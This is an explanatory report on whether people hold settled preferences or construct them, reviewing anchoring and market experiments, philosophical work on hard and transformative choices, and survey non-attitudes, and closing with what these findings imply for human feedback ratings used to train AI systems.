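In the experiment with the longer noises, students also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, including spoiled milk, a blood test and a missed bus. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. After the experiment with three anchors, students chose between 30 seconds of noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vise. Seventy-two percent of those who had started with the low anchor chose the noise, compared with 64 percent of those who had started with the high one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

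These experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest effect. But they suggest that the students had a fairly settled idea of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of how much money would make up for it. That would also explain why the wine buyers knew which bottle was better but not what either was worth.

The missing piece needn't involve money. In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 59 people at Berkeley tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the noise. Half then considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized glass of the mixture or hear one minute of the noise, and the other half considered the same choice with three minutes of noise. Afterwards they all chose between glasses of various sizes and noises of various lengths. On average, the one-minute group preferred the noise to the drink if it lasted no more than 82 seconds, while the limit for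 the three-minute group was 162 seconds.

The cancer patient could be in the same position. They may know from experience that nausea is worse than tiredness, but have no set rate for trading nausea against months of life, which is what the doctor is asking for.

### When people don't know whether something is good or bad

Someone with no idea what a thing is worth might still know whether they want it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested this with poetry in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. The title refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom has to whitewash a fence and pretends it is a treat until his friends pay him for a turn.

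Ariely told 146 Berkeley students that he would give a 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. He asked half whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3 percent of them said yes. He asked the others whether they would attend if he paid them $2, and 59 percent said yes. All of the students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35 percent now wanted to hear when and where it would take place, compared with only 8 percent of those asked about being paid.

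In a second experiment, MIT students put a price on one, three and six minutes of the reading. The opening question influenced whether they offered money or asked for it. Those who had first considered paying were on average willing to pay, while those who had first considered being paid wanted compensation. Both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

A student might reasonably infer that an event with an admission fee is better than one that pays its audience. To rule out this explanation, Ariely first read aloud for a minute to a new class of 81 students, so they had heard a sample. He then handed out a form with both questions on it. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit answered the question about receiving money, and the rest answered the one about paying, so they could see that the assignment was random. Of those who had considered paying, 49 percent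 were then willing to attend for free, compared with 9 percent of those who had considered receiving money.

This result shows that an arbitrary question can change whether some people want to attend, but not that the students had no preferences about poetry. On average, students in both groups wanted to be paid, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other, and only a fifth of those who considered paying agreed to the price on their form. Ariely and colleagues chose the reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. The question probably had the most influence on students who were already nearly indifferent about attending.

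The last digit also set the dollar amount in the question, from $0 to $9, but only the direction of payment affected the students' later valuations, not the amount. This fits later evidence that plainly random numbers are weaker anchors than the first experiments suggested.

### How well the anchoring results have held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the original recording. The students asked for 19.6 cents on average after the 10-cent anchor, 22.8 cents without an anchor and 25.2 cents after the 50-cent anchor. The high-anchor group asked for 29 percent more than the low-anchor group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, the high-anchor group asked for 50 percent more.

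Relative to the spread of individual prices, the effect was 0.26, less than a third of the original 0.94. It also depended on how the researchers treated very high prices. Following the original method, they counted any price above 100 cents as 101, because the computer never offered more than 100. Without this adjustment, the averages were almost identical, 27.9 cents for the low anchor and 27.8 for the high one.

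The replication doesn't refute the original. Its margin of error overlaps with the original's, and runs from a small effect in the opposite direction to a fairly large one in the same direction. Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion from one small experiment. They also couldn't compare the results in detail, because the original data from the noise experiment no longer exist.

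Other replications had similar results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In a larger experiment in Amsterdam, 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price. They then named their lowest selling price. Students with die rolls in the top quarter asked for only about 4 percent more than those in the bottom quarter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

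The die may matter because nobody could mistake its result for information. This is less clear for social security digits, since about a third of participants in an experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999) said they had thought the digits were informative. Someone who raises their offer because they take a number as a hint about a product's price may simply be uncertain about the price.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies in which people saw an anchor and then stated a buying or selling price. The overall correlation between anchor and price was 0.29 or 0.27, depending on the statistical method. At 0.29, the anchor accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in prices. In the original social security experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

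The average correlation was 0.21 for random anchors and 0.42 for anchors somewhat relevant to the product, such as a price supposedly paid by another buyer. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Li and colleagues found no clear statistical sign that journals had favored positive results, but warn that the true effect could be smaller if researchers left small studies with weak results unpublished.

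The evidence therefore supports a modest average anchoring effect that varies a great deal between studies. A random number is unlikely to triple what most people will pay for a keyboard. But a weak anchoring effect doesn't prove that people had an exact price in mind. Someone with a wide range of acceptable prices may ignore a random number and still respond to a more persuasive cue, such as what other people seem to pay.

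### The case for undiscovered preferences

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their early answers may contain many kinds of errors, which should disappear as they gain experience. Much of the evidence in this report so far comes from people who answered unfamiliar questions only once or twice, when Plott would expect errors.

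Everyday life offers many apparent examples of undiscovered preferences. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) mention that one of them avoided celeriac for years because she expected to dislike it, then tried it and liked it. She may have had a taste for it all along.

Delaney and colleagues made sure such hidden tastes existed in their experiment by assigning them. In an online game, 646 people spent a budget on bread and fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only a rough estimate of it until they bought that fruit.

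Players switched between options mostly in the early rounds, while they were still learning. Later their choices became stable, but they hadn't tried everything, so they kept losing points. Suppose one fruit is worth 78 points but looks like 60. A player who always takes the best-looking option will stick with bread, which looks better, and never find out. If another fruit is worth 55 but looks like 70, the player will buy it once and learn its real value. Overly pessimistic guesses can last forever because people don't try the options they underrate.

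So stable choices don't show that someone has discovered their preferences, because the person may only have stopped trying new things. This also complicates the test of starting points, since two people with identical tastes could settle on different options if one had a bad first impression. The test works only if everyone has enough experience of every option, as the participants in the noise experiment had when they named their prices. The cancer patient can't easily meet that condition, because nobody can live through both treatments from the same starting point and then choose.

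### What repeated trading corrects

Markets could help people discover their preferences by making mistakes costly. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to its owner but she asks £6 for it. If the market price is £5, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1, which gives her a reason to ask for less next time. Economists call this *market discipline*.

Prices can also affect people through *shaping*, in which people move their valuations towards the prices they see, even when those prices carry no information about what the thing is worth to them. Shaping is hard to separate from market discipline, because in both cases the owner who asked £6 and saw a price of £5 will ask for less.

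Shaping can look like discovery. People usually ask for more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and several experiments found that this gap shrinks with repeated trading. But many of these experiments used auctions in which the second-highest bid or the second-lowest asking price set the market price. Buyers therefore saw a price near the top of the bids and may have raised their own, while sellers saw one near the bottom of the asking prices and may have lowered theirs. These changes could shrink the gap even if nobody learned what they wanted.

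Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, avoided this by using the middle bid or asking price in each group as the market price. In groups of five or seven, their 175 participants traded a safe bet with an 81 percent chance of £4 and a long shot with a 19 percent chance of £18. Each bet had a buying auction and a selling auction, each with six rounds, and at the end participants chose between the two bets.

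The gap between buying and selling prices shrank. For the long shot, participants at first asked for £1.46 more as sellers than they offered as buyers, but only £0.53 more by the last round. Among the traders whose bids set the market price, the gap fell from £1.65 to £0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Market discipline predicts this pattern because mistakes cost money mainly when a person's value is close to the market price.

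Preference reversals didn't fade in the same way. In the first round of selling, 49 people made the usual reversal, choosing the safe bet but putting a higher price on the long shot, and 10 did the opposite. In the last round, 42 made the usual reversal and 19 the opposite, so the total rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the usual reversal went from 39 people to 41, and the opposite one from 10 to 12.

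Loomes and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. Some people set high selling prices because they treat an auction like haggling, and they can learn from trading that this doesn't help them. But a person who prices a long shot by starting from its £18 prize isn't misunderstanding the auction. They can learn from the market price whether they sold the bet, but nothing about what it is worth to them.

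As in Las Vegas, the reversals were also still too lopsided to come from random errors that are equally common in both directions. A more flexible noise model might explain the imbalance. A long shot has a larger prize, so its prices can vary over a wider range, and random picks from that range could often land above the price of the safe bet.

The spread of the differences between a person's selling and buying prices also changed very little over the six rounds. Practice brought the two prices closer together on average, but it didn't make individuals more exact. Loomes and colleagues conclude that people's valuations of the bets are imprecise and that market experience doesn't remove this imprecision.

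### Prices without discipline

To see shaping on its own, researchers need a market that shows people prices without correcting their mistakes. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found a way to create one. Suppose an owner asks £6 for a ticket that is worth £4 to her. If the market price is £8, she sells for £8 whether she asks £4 or £6, so she loses no money by her mistake. As long as the price stays far above her value, the market gives her no reason to correct it.

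Their 204 participants sold lottery tickets in repeated auctions. Some had a cheap ticket, with an 80 percent chance of £2 and a 20 percent chance of £9, worth £3.40 on average, and others had an expensive ticket worth £12.60. Isoni and colleagues put owners of both kinds into the same market without telling them that other people held different tickets. They also added one person with a ticket that paid either £7 or £9. Nobody could ask for less than their ticket's smallest prize or more than its largest, so with this mix of owners the middle asking price always fell between £7 and £9.

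Owners of cheap tickets therefore saw prices far above what their tickets were worth, and 68 percent of them sold in all of the first seven rounds. They had almost no costly mistakes to learn from, yet their average asking price rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In ordinary markets, where everyone held the same cheap ticket, the average asking price fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of expensive tickets saw prices that were too low for them, and their average asking price fell from £10.91 to £10.09, compared with a smaller fall from £11.17 to £10.97 in ordinary markets.

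Isoni and colleagues then restored discipline by moving people into new markets where everyone held the same kind of ticket. If people have exact underlying values, prices should then return to the level of the ordinary markets, but if they have no underlying values at all, there is no reason to expect this.

Prices moved part of the way back toward those in the ordinary markets. Owners of cheap tickets lowered their average asking price from £5.67 to £5.35 as soon as they joined the new group, before they had seen any prices there. The market price then fell from £5.53 in the first round to £4.42 in the eighth, still above the £3.68 at which it had ended in the ordinary markets. Expensive tickets ended at £10.33, compared with £10.93 in the ordinary markets. Both differences in final price were statistically significant.

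Another part of the experiment used a weaker cue. Each participant had a ticket with a 5 percent chance of £50 and a 95 percent chance of £1. Before trading, participants predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and went down, while the other started at £1 to £2 and went up. After one round, the average market price was £10.19 in groups with the high list and £6.90 in groups with the low one. After eight rounds, the prices had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, which narrowed the gap from £3.29 to £1.95.

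Isoni and colleagues suggest that people know what something is worth to them only to within a range. Suppose an owner is sure that her ticket is worth at least £3.50 and at most £4.50. If she asks £6 and the market price is £5.50, she fails to sell, knows she has made a mistake and lowers her price. But if she asks £4.40 and the market price is £4.20, she can't tell whether she should have sold. Market discipline pulls prices back to the edge of the range, but cues can still affect where they end up inside it.

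This is close to the range of acceptable prices that Ariely and colleagues proposed for wine, and it fits the unchanged spread that Loomes and colleagues found. It also partly supports each side of the dispute, because the limits of the range exist before trading starts, as Plott would expect, but the exact price within them is unformed.

The market experiments can't fully rule out discovery. Eight rounds may be too few, although a statistical projection by Isoni and colleagues suggested that cheap tickets would level off at different prices, £4.23 after shaping and £3.67 without it. More importantly, participants learned about prices round by round but didn't play out a lottery until the end of the session, so they couldn't learn how it feels to win or lose while they were still setting prices. The noise experiment is the better test of discovery through experience because it let people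 repeatedly experience what they were pricing, but its main result was much weaker when Maniadis and colleagues repeated it.

### Applying the tests

All these tests compare groups, so they can show whether a type of question tends to have a settled answer, but not directly whether a particular person has one. The doctor can't get the same patient's first answer both after mentioning three months and after mentioning twelve. Asking again later with a different number doesn't solve this, because the patient may repeat the first answer to be consistent. The doctor can still look for the limits of the patient's range, for example by asking whether one extra month would be too little and two years would be enough.

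| Test | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Give groups different random numbers before they set a price | Large gaps in the first experiments by Ariely and colleagues, a modest effect across the 53 studies of Li and colleagues, and none with a die | Noise alone can't explain the gaps, but some people may have taken the numbers as information |
| Let people experience what they are pricing | Gap lasted nine rounds in the original noise experiment; Maniadis and colleagues found no clear gap | Unformed price, on weak evidence |
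| Show later numbers that conflict with the first | The first number had more influence | Unformed price that the first answer helps to fix |
| Ask people to rank the noise against other annoyances | The anchor had no detectable effect | Settled dislike, with no settled price for it |
| Ask first about paying or about receiving money | 49 against 9 percent would attend a free reading in the study by Ariely and colleagues | Unformed preference in people close to the line |
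| Repeat buying and selling | Gap between the two prices mostly faded in the markets of Loomes and colleagues | Errors that practice can correct |
| Compare choices with prices after repeated trading | Reversals remained about as common | Neither evenly balanced noise nor discovery through trading |
| Shape prices, then make mistakes costly | Effect partly wore off in the markets of Isoni and colleagues | Settled range, with an unformed price inside it |

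## Judging which values are likely to be unformed

Experiments with anchors and markets need many participants, so doctors and survey designers can't run one for every question they might ask. Whoever asks usually has to judge from the question itself whether people are likely to have an answer ready. They have to judge each question separately, because hardly anyone in this field thinks that people construct all their preferences. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) call consumer choice "inherently constructive", but they also acknowledge that people have firm and stable preferences for some things.

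### What makes construction likely

Bettman and colleagues attribute constructed preferences to limited mental capacity. People can't keep a ranking of everything they might be asked about, so they work out many answers when they need them, using whatever strategy suits the task.

Slovic lists several of these strategies. Suppose a nurse has two job offers, one with better pay and one with better hours. She may ignore the identical pensions and a small difference in the commute, and take the job that is better on whatever matters most to her. Or she may look for more points in favor of one job, such as a nearby park, until it seems better in every way that counts. Both strategies are sensible, but they can lead her to different jobs, and time pressure or the wording of the offers can affect which strategy she uses.

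Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Importance is harder to understand as a cause than the other two, since people think harder about things that matter to them, which should help them form a view. It probably matters because most people rarely make important choices, and because these choices often require giving up one valued thing for another. For example, few people buy more than a handful of homes, so few have learned how much garden they would give up for a shorter commute.

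Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested what kind of experience helps. They had 84 students judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. In a warm-up, one group only read descriptions of the noises and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which the two noises were identical but one earned more points. The fourth made hard choices, for example between a quieter noise and a louder one that earned more. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and finally rated all ten.

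Choices became more consistent with the final ratings as the students made more of them. In the group that had heard the noises without choosing, 35 percent of the early choices conflicted with the ratings, compared with 21 percent of the last ones. Conflicts also declined significantly in the other groups, except the one that had practiced on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely think this group had settled its preferences during the warm-up. The evidence for this is weak, because the total number of conflicts didn't differ significantly between the groups.

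The result for confidence was clearer. Students who had practiced on easy choices felt significantly surer of their later choices than those who had practiced on hard ones, although they were no more consistent. They had apparently learned from the easy choices that choosing was simple. So a confident answer is weak evidence that someone has a settled preference, especially if they have never had to give anything up for it.

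### From an answer for everything to a few basic values

In his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possibilities. At one end, people have *articulated values*, meaning they have a ready answer to any question they might be asked, so the elicitor only has to ask clearly. In *Knowing What You Want*, an essay first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call a similar view "an article of faith" among researchers who study values and attitudes.

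At the other end, people have only a few *basic values*, plus firm answers to the familiar questions they have settled through experience and thought. They have to infer all their other answers. Between these extremes, people have *partial perspectives*, which help them answer a new question but don't settle it.

Suppose a council asks residents about a proposed bypass. A woman who has campaigned against it for ten years has an articulated value. Her neighbor is convinced that new roads attract more traffic, but has never weighed this against the noise on the present road, so he has a partial perspective. A third resident cares about quiet, safety and jobs, but has never thought about roads. If the council sent all three the same form, the third resident would have to work out a view while filling it in.

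Fischhoff also listed circumstances in which people are more likely to have articulated values. These include when the question is familiar to the person, affects them, or has been discussed in public. It also helps if the options have few consequences, and if the person has experienced those consequences and can easily compare them. Answering in a single role helps too, since someone asked about a factory closure as both a parent and an employee may have two answers. An elicitor can check for most of these circumstances before asking anything.

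Inferring an answer involves several steps, each of which can go wrong separately. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) distinguishes four: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more basic ones, and expressing the value publicly, for example in dollars. Only the third step involves forming a preference. A resident who misunderstands where the bypass would go may give a different answer every week despite having a settled view about roads near schools.

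Fischhoff's work on environmental surveys shows how hard the later steps can be. In *Eliciting Environmental Values* (1997), a progress report on research that included a river cleanup, he describes how people tend to value different quantities of a good similarly. Someone might offer $30 to clean one stretch of river and about the same to clean five. They may care about clean rivers but have no rate for converting miles into dollars. Other readings are possible, and Fischhoff reports that his results contradict several of the usual explanations. He also found that people understood in general that their budgets were limited, but had difficulty applying this to a specific case.

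An elicitor can misjudge in either direction where a person falls on this range. If the council treats the third resident as though he had an articulated value, it will record whatever the form happened to bring to mind. If it puts the campaigner through a long interview meant to help her form a view, it may talk her out of one she already had.

### The objection that some preferences come first

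In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers have taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. He accepts that people often construct preferences, but attributes much of the evidence to their difficulty in judging a product's attributes in absolute terms. Few shoppers know whether 1.5 cubic feet is a good size for a microwave oven, so they compare it with whatever else is on the shelf. An experimenter can then change their choice by changing what is on the shelf.

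Simonson believes that people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that exist before anyone tests them and may lie dormant until the right product appears. His examples include a pillow he liked immediately and the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller. Nobody could have reported liking that controller before it existed, but many people may already have been disposed to enjoy it.

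Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's article, largely agree. They point out that some of the best-known evidence for construction depends on preferences people already had. One example is the *attraction effect*, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose a traveler is considering two hotels:

- **Hotel A:** 10 minutes from the center, €120.
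- **Hotel B:** 30 minutes from the center, €80.

Adding a third hotel, 15 minutes away and costing €130, tends to draw people towards A, which is closer and cheaper. This can only work if the traveler already prefers shorter walks and lower prices. But they lack a settled idea of how many euros a minute's walk is worth.

Kivetz and colleagues discuss a formula by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two kinds of preference. In slightly simplified notation, the value of option x in a set of options S is

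V(x, S) = v(x) + w · g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person in any setting, g(x, S) is what the other options add to its appeal, and w is how strongly the person responds to them. Suppose v is 10 for hotel A and 11 for hotel B, and the third hotel adds 3w to A and nothing to B. The traveler will switch to A if 10 + 3w is more than 11, which requires w to be more than ⅓. If v were 20 for hotel B, w would have to be more than 3⅓. On this model, the setting mainly changes choices between options of similar value, which would explain why both sides can find so many examples.

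An observer sees only the choice and has to infer v and g from it, so the formula doesn't settle the dispute. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference. Simonson may have had a dormant liking for that kind of pillow, or something about the shop may have made it attractive.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that constructed preferences can be stable, and they find the idea of an "inherent" preference unclear. They also note that the setting can influence how much people enjoy a thing, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Liking the pillow after sleeping on it for a week therefore wouldn't prove that the preference had existed all along. They would rather study the conditions under which preferences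 become stable.

Simonson's objection defeats the claim that people construct all their preferences. An inherent preference for something a person has never encountered exists before they discover it, and food and comfort provide plausible cases. But his argument doesn't settle whether people already have a view of how much of one thing they would give up for another, and it even relies on their difficulty with such trade-offs. Kivetz and colleagues similarly suggest that someone with a lasting wish for a faster computer may still have to construct, in the shop, how much a faster processor matters to them.

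### What stays the same over months and years

If people have basic values to reason from, those values should be much the same when researchers ask again later. Many surveys use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that people everywhere recognize ten broad values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, but rank them differently. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used two long-running German surveys that question the same people repeatedly, and found that these priorities changed little in adulthood.

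Researchers often measure stability by the correlation between two rounds of answers, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another. A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed. If each answer is a fixed value plus a random error, the expected correlation is

r = variance of the fixed values / (variance of the fixed values + variance of the errors)

When the errors vary as much as the values do, r is 0.5, even though nobody's values have changed. A high correlation doesn't rule out change either, since r could still be 1 if everyone came to care more about security by the same amount.

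Answers can also depend on how a value is worded. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes three experiments in which people judged the importance of Schwartz's values, labelled with general names such as "benevolence" or with examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". In all three, answers agreed less when the labels changed. People may respond consistently to a word without having an equally consistent view of what it stands for. "Power", for instance, can mean influence to one person and wealth to another.

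Attitudes to risk are also stable in some respects. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months. People's self-reported willingness to take risks was much more stable than their behavior in games for money, and the two were only weakly related. A person may therefore have a lasting tendency to be cautious but no single rate at which they trade risk for money.

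Some evidence suggests that people return to a baseline after constructing a preference. While choosing between options with several features, people come to place more value on the features of the option they are about to pick. When psychologists repeated such a task after six to eight weeks, these valuations had nearly returned to their original levels. They then shifted again to favor whichever option people chose the second time. The people in these experiments had fairly stable views about the features and built the rest of their preference anew each time.

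Not all constructed preferences fade quickly. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) found, as its title indicates, that they are short-lived. But *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the research as mixed, with some reports of constructed preferences that lasted for years. A stable answer could therefore be one the person constructed long ago. Stability is better evidence of a settled value when the person gives the same answer across different settings and wordings.

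### When the experience changes the person

Some choices remain unfamiliar no matter how fully they are described. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child.

On the usual view, choosing rationally requires estimating how good each outcome would be. Paul argues that a childless person can't do this by imagining parenthood, because they don't know what it would be like for them. Even if they could, parenthood may change their priorities, so it is unclear whether they should judge it by what they care about now or by what they would care about afterwards.

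These two problems correspond to different kinds of missing preference. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit that Paul also discusses, tells people something new without changing their other concerns, and someone who has never tried it may have an undiscovered preference. But a person who never wanted children and comes to love being a parent has acquired a new preference. Even a perfect forecast of that change wouldn't reveal a wish they already had.

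The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that people can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. A childless person can consider how similar people felt after becoming parents and assign probabilities to their own reactions. This works well where their values are merely undiscovered, but they must still decide how much weight to give to the person they might become, and they may have no settled view on that. Paul also worries that relying on statistics about other people would make the choice less their own. She suggests they ask themselves whether they want to find out who they would become.

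### When neither option is better

Familiarity with the options doesn't always produce a preference. The philosopher Ruth Chang writes about *hard choices*, in which each option is better in some ways and neither is better overall. One of her examples is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Someone might know both professions well and still not prefer either.

Chang argues that the two careers can't be equally good, because if they were, adding $500 to the lawyer's salary would settle the choice, and for most people torn between them it wouldn't. The same test distinguished indifference from the "preferential gaps" that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, but Chang's claim is about how good the careers are, not just how people feel about them. She calls such options "on a par".

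Other philosophers explain these cases differently. One career may be better although the person can't tell which, in which case there is still something to find out. Or, as John Broome has argued, the word "better" may be too vague to settle the matter.

If Chang is right, the person can settle the choice by *committing* to one option. Someone who commits to philosophy gives themselves a new reason to pursue it. Chang limits this to cases where the person's other reasons don't decide between the options, so committing to a bad career doesn't make it a good one. An elicitor who asked before the commitment would have found no preference, however well-informed the person was.

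The psychologist David Krantz reached a related conclusion without relying on Chang's theory. As Slovic reports, Krantz suggested that people have many goals with no common measure, so there may be nothing for them to maximize. In his account, people act as problem solvers and may rank only some of their options.

### Sorting some examples

These criteria apply to individual questions rather than to whole topics, because a person can have a settled answer to one question about food and none to another.

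| Question | Relevant circumstances | Likely status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like this familiar food? | Eaten often, with immediate feedback | Settled | High |
| Would you like a food you have never tried? | One taste may be enough to find out | Mostly undiscovered | Fairly high |
| What would you pay to protect a distant wetland? | No such purchase before, and no common unit | Exact price unformed, within limits | Fairly high |
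| How many months of life would you give up to avoid severe side effects? | Often no experience of either, and a painful trade-off | Often unformed, within limits | Moderate |
| Should people be allowed to use memory-enhancing brain implants? | Unfamiliar, with uncertain consequences | Unformed for many people | Moderate |

Even with a new food, one taste may not be enough, because people can learn to like coffee or chili over many years.

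Economists have argued most over the wetland. They often use *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for an environmental improvement if they could buy it. Slovic considers answering such a survey the kind of complex, unfamiliar task for which people lack stable preferences. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic cite further criticisms in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, including that these surveys leave out important information and measure what people intend rather than what they do.

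Many economists still think that good surveys can produce useful estimates. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, by Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, recommends best practices for such surveys, including those that value places people may never use. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government may learn from a careful survey that residents would pay something for the wetland but not a month's wages, even if most of them had no exact price in mind. Whether a value is likely to be unformed also depends on who is answering. A birdwatcher who pays every year to visit the wetland has already had to decide whether a visit is worth the price.

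The distinction between values and preferences matters most for end-of-life care. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a paper on deciding for people who can't consent to research, treats personal values as fairly stable and preferences as something people construct as they gain information. A doctor can treat a long-held wish to die at home as settled, but how the patient would trade nausea against months of life is less certain. *A new method for valuing health* points out that surveys ask people to value health states they have probably never experienced, and that respondents may simplify the task by considering only some of the symptoms. But a patient who has been through a similar treatment may have a definite answer, so the doctor should ask about past experience before assuming the patient has none.

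New technologies are the least certain case because people's positions can change quickly. Few people have used a brain implant, and some who answer a survey about one will have no opinion. Others will already have a firm answer, for example because their religion forbids altering a healthy body. As public debate continues, more people will hear the arguments and settle on a view, so a judgment that their values are unformed may be right one year and wrong a few years later.

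## Checking whether the feedback that trains AI contains preferences

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call such an answer a *non-attitude*. The idea comes from Philip Converse's "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), which used a panel survey that asked the same sample of Americans about political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview correlated only weakly with their answers in the next.

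The same people were asked in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their 1956 answers matched their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers. If their opinions had been drifting, the match should have been worse after four years than after two. Converse concluded that some people had a firm view and kept it, while many others had no attitude to measure and answered more or less at random.

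In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen replied that the questions were at fault. If a question is vague, people with stable opinions will interpret it differently each time. Suppose the correlation between any two interviews is 0.4. This could happen if 40 percent of people had fixed opinions and the rest tossed a coin, or if everyone had a fixed opinion but vague wording added errors with 1.5 times the variance of the opinions. A longer gap between interviews wouldn't change the correlation in either case, so the correlations can't show which account is right.

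John Zaller offered a third account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people hold many, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and base their answers on whichever come to mind. Someone asked about foreign aid may think of hungry children one day and wasted money the next. Their answers vary, but each reflects something they care about.

### What alignment research takes for granted

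RLHF depends on the answers of paid raters, so it faces the same problem. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer chatbot answer A to answer B, and the other 40 percent have no preference and click at random. A will win 80 percent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns a score gap of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80/20. It would learn the same gap if 80 percent preferred A and 20 percent preferred B. Developers therefore can't tell from a single round of comparisons whether a fifth of raters prefer B or none do.

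Researchers rarely discuss what the ratings stand for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, although 90 percent treated them as measurable. 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91 percent didn't specify whose values they meant.

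Smart and colleagues also judged that 53 percent of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because two people reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time. We would also expect most papers in the sample to rely on preferences, because it includes only frequently cited papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI with human feedback.

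### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four kinds:

| Kind of rating | What produces it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
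| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it |

A rater comparing a blunt and a gentle reply to the cancer patient could easily produce the second kind, because honesty might seem most important on one day and kindness on another.

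To tell the kinds apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items over time, rewording them, changing their order and comparing related items. They treat answers that change over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording as a sign of constructed preferences. They accept that these tests miss some problems. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every test, even if developers want to know which reply is more informative.

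### How often raters contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

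Both figures include differences that a person with stable preferences might produce. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful. For example, one request asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the other also asked for a description of the injuries. Someone who rated the second request 20 points higher understood the task, but their ratings are among the 35.7 percent counted as inconsistent. For the three pairs with equivalent requests, 70.8 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart.

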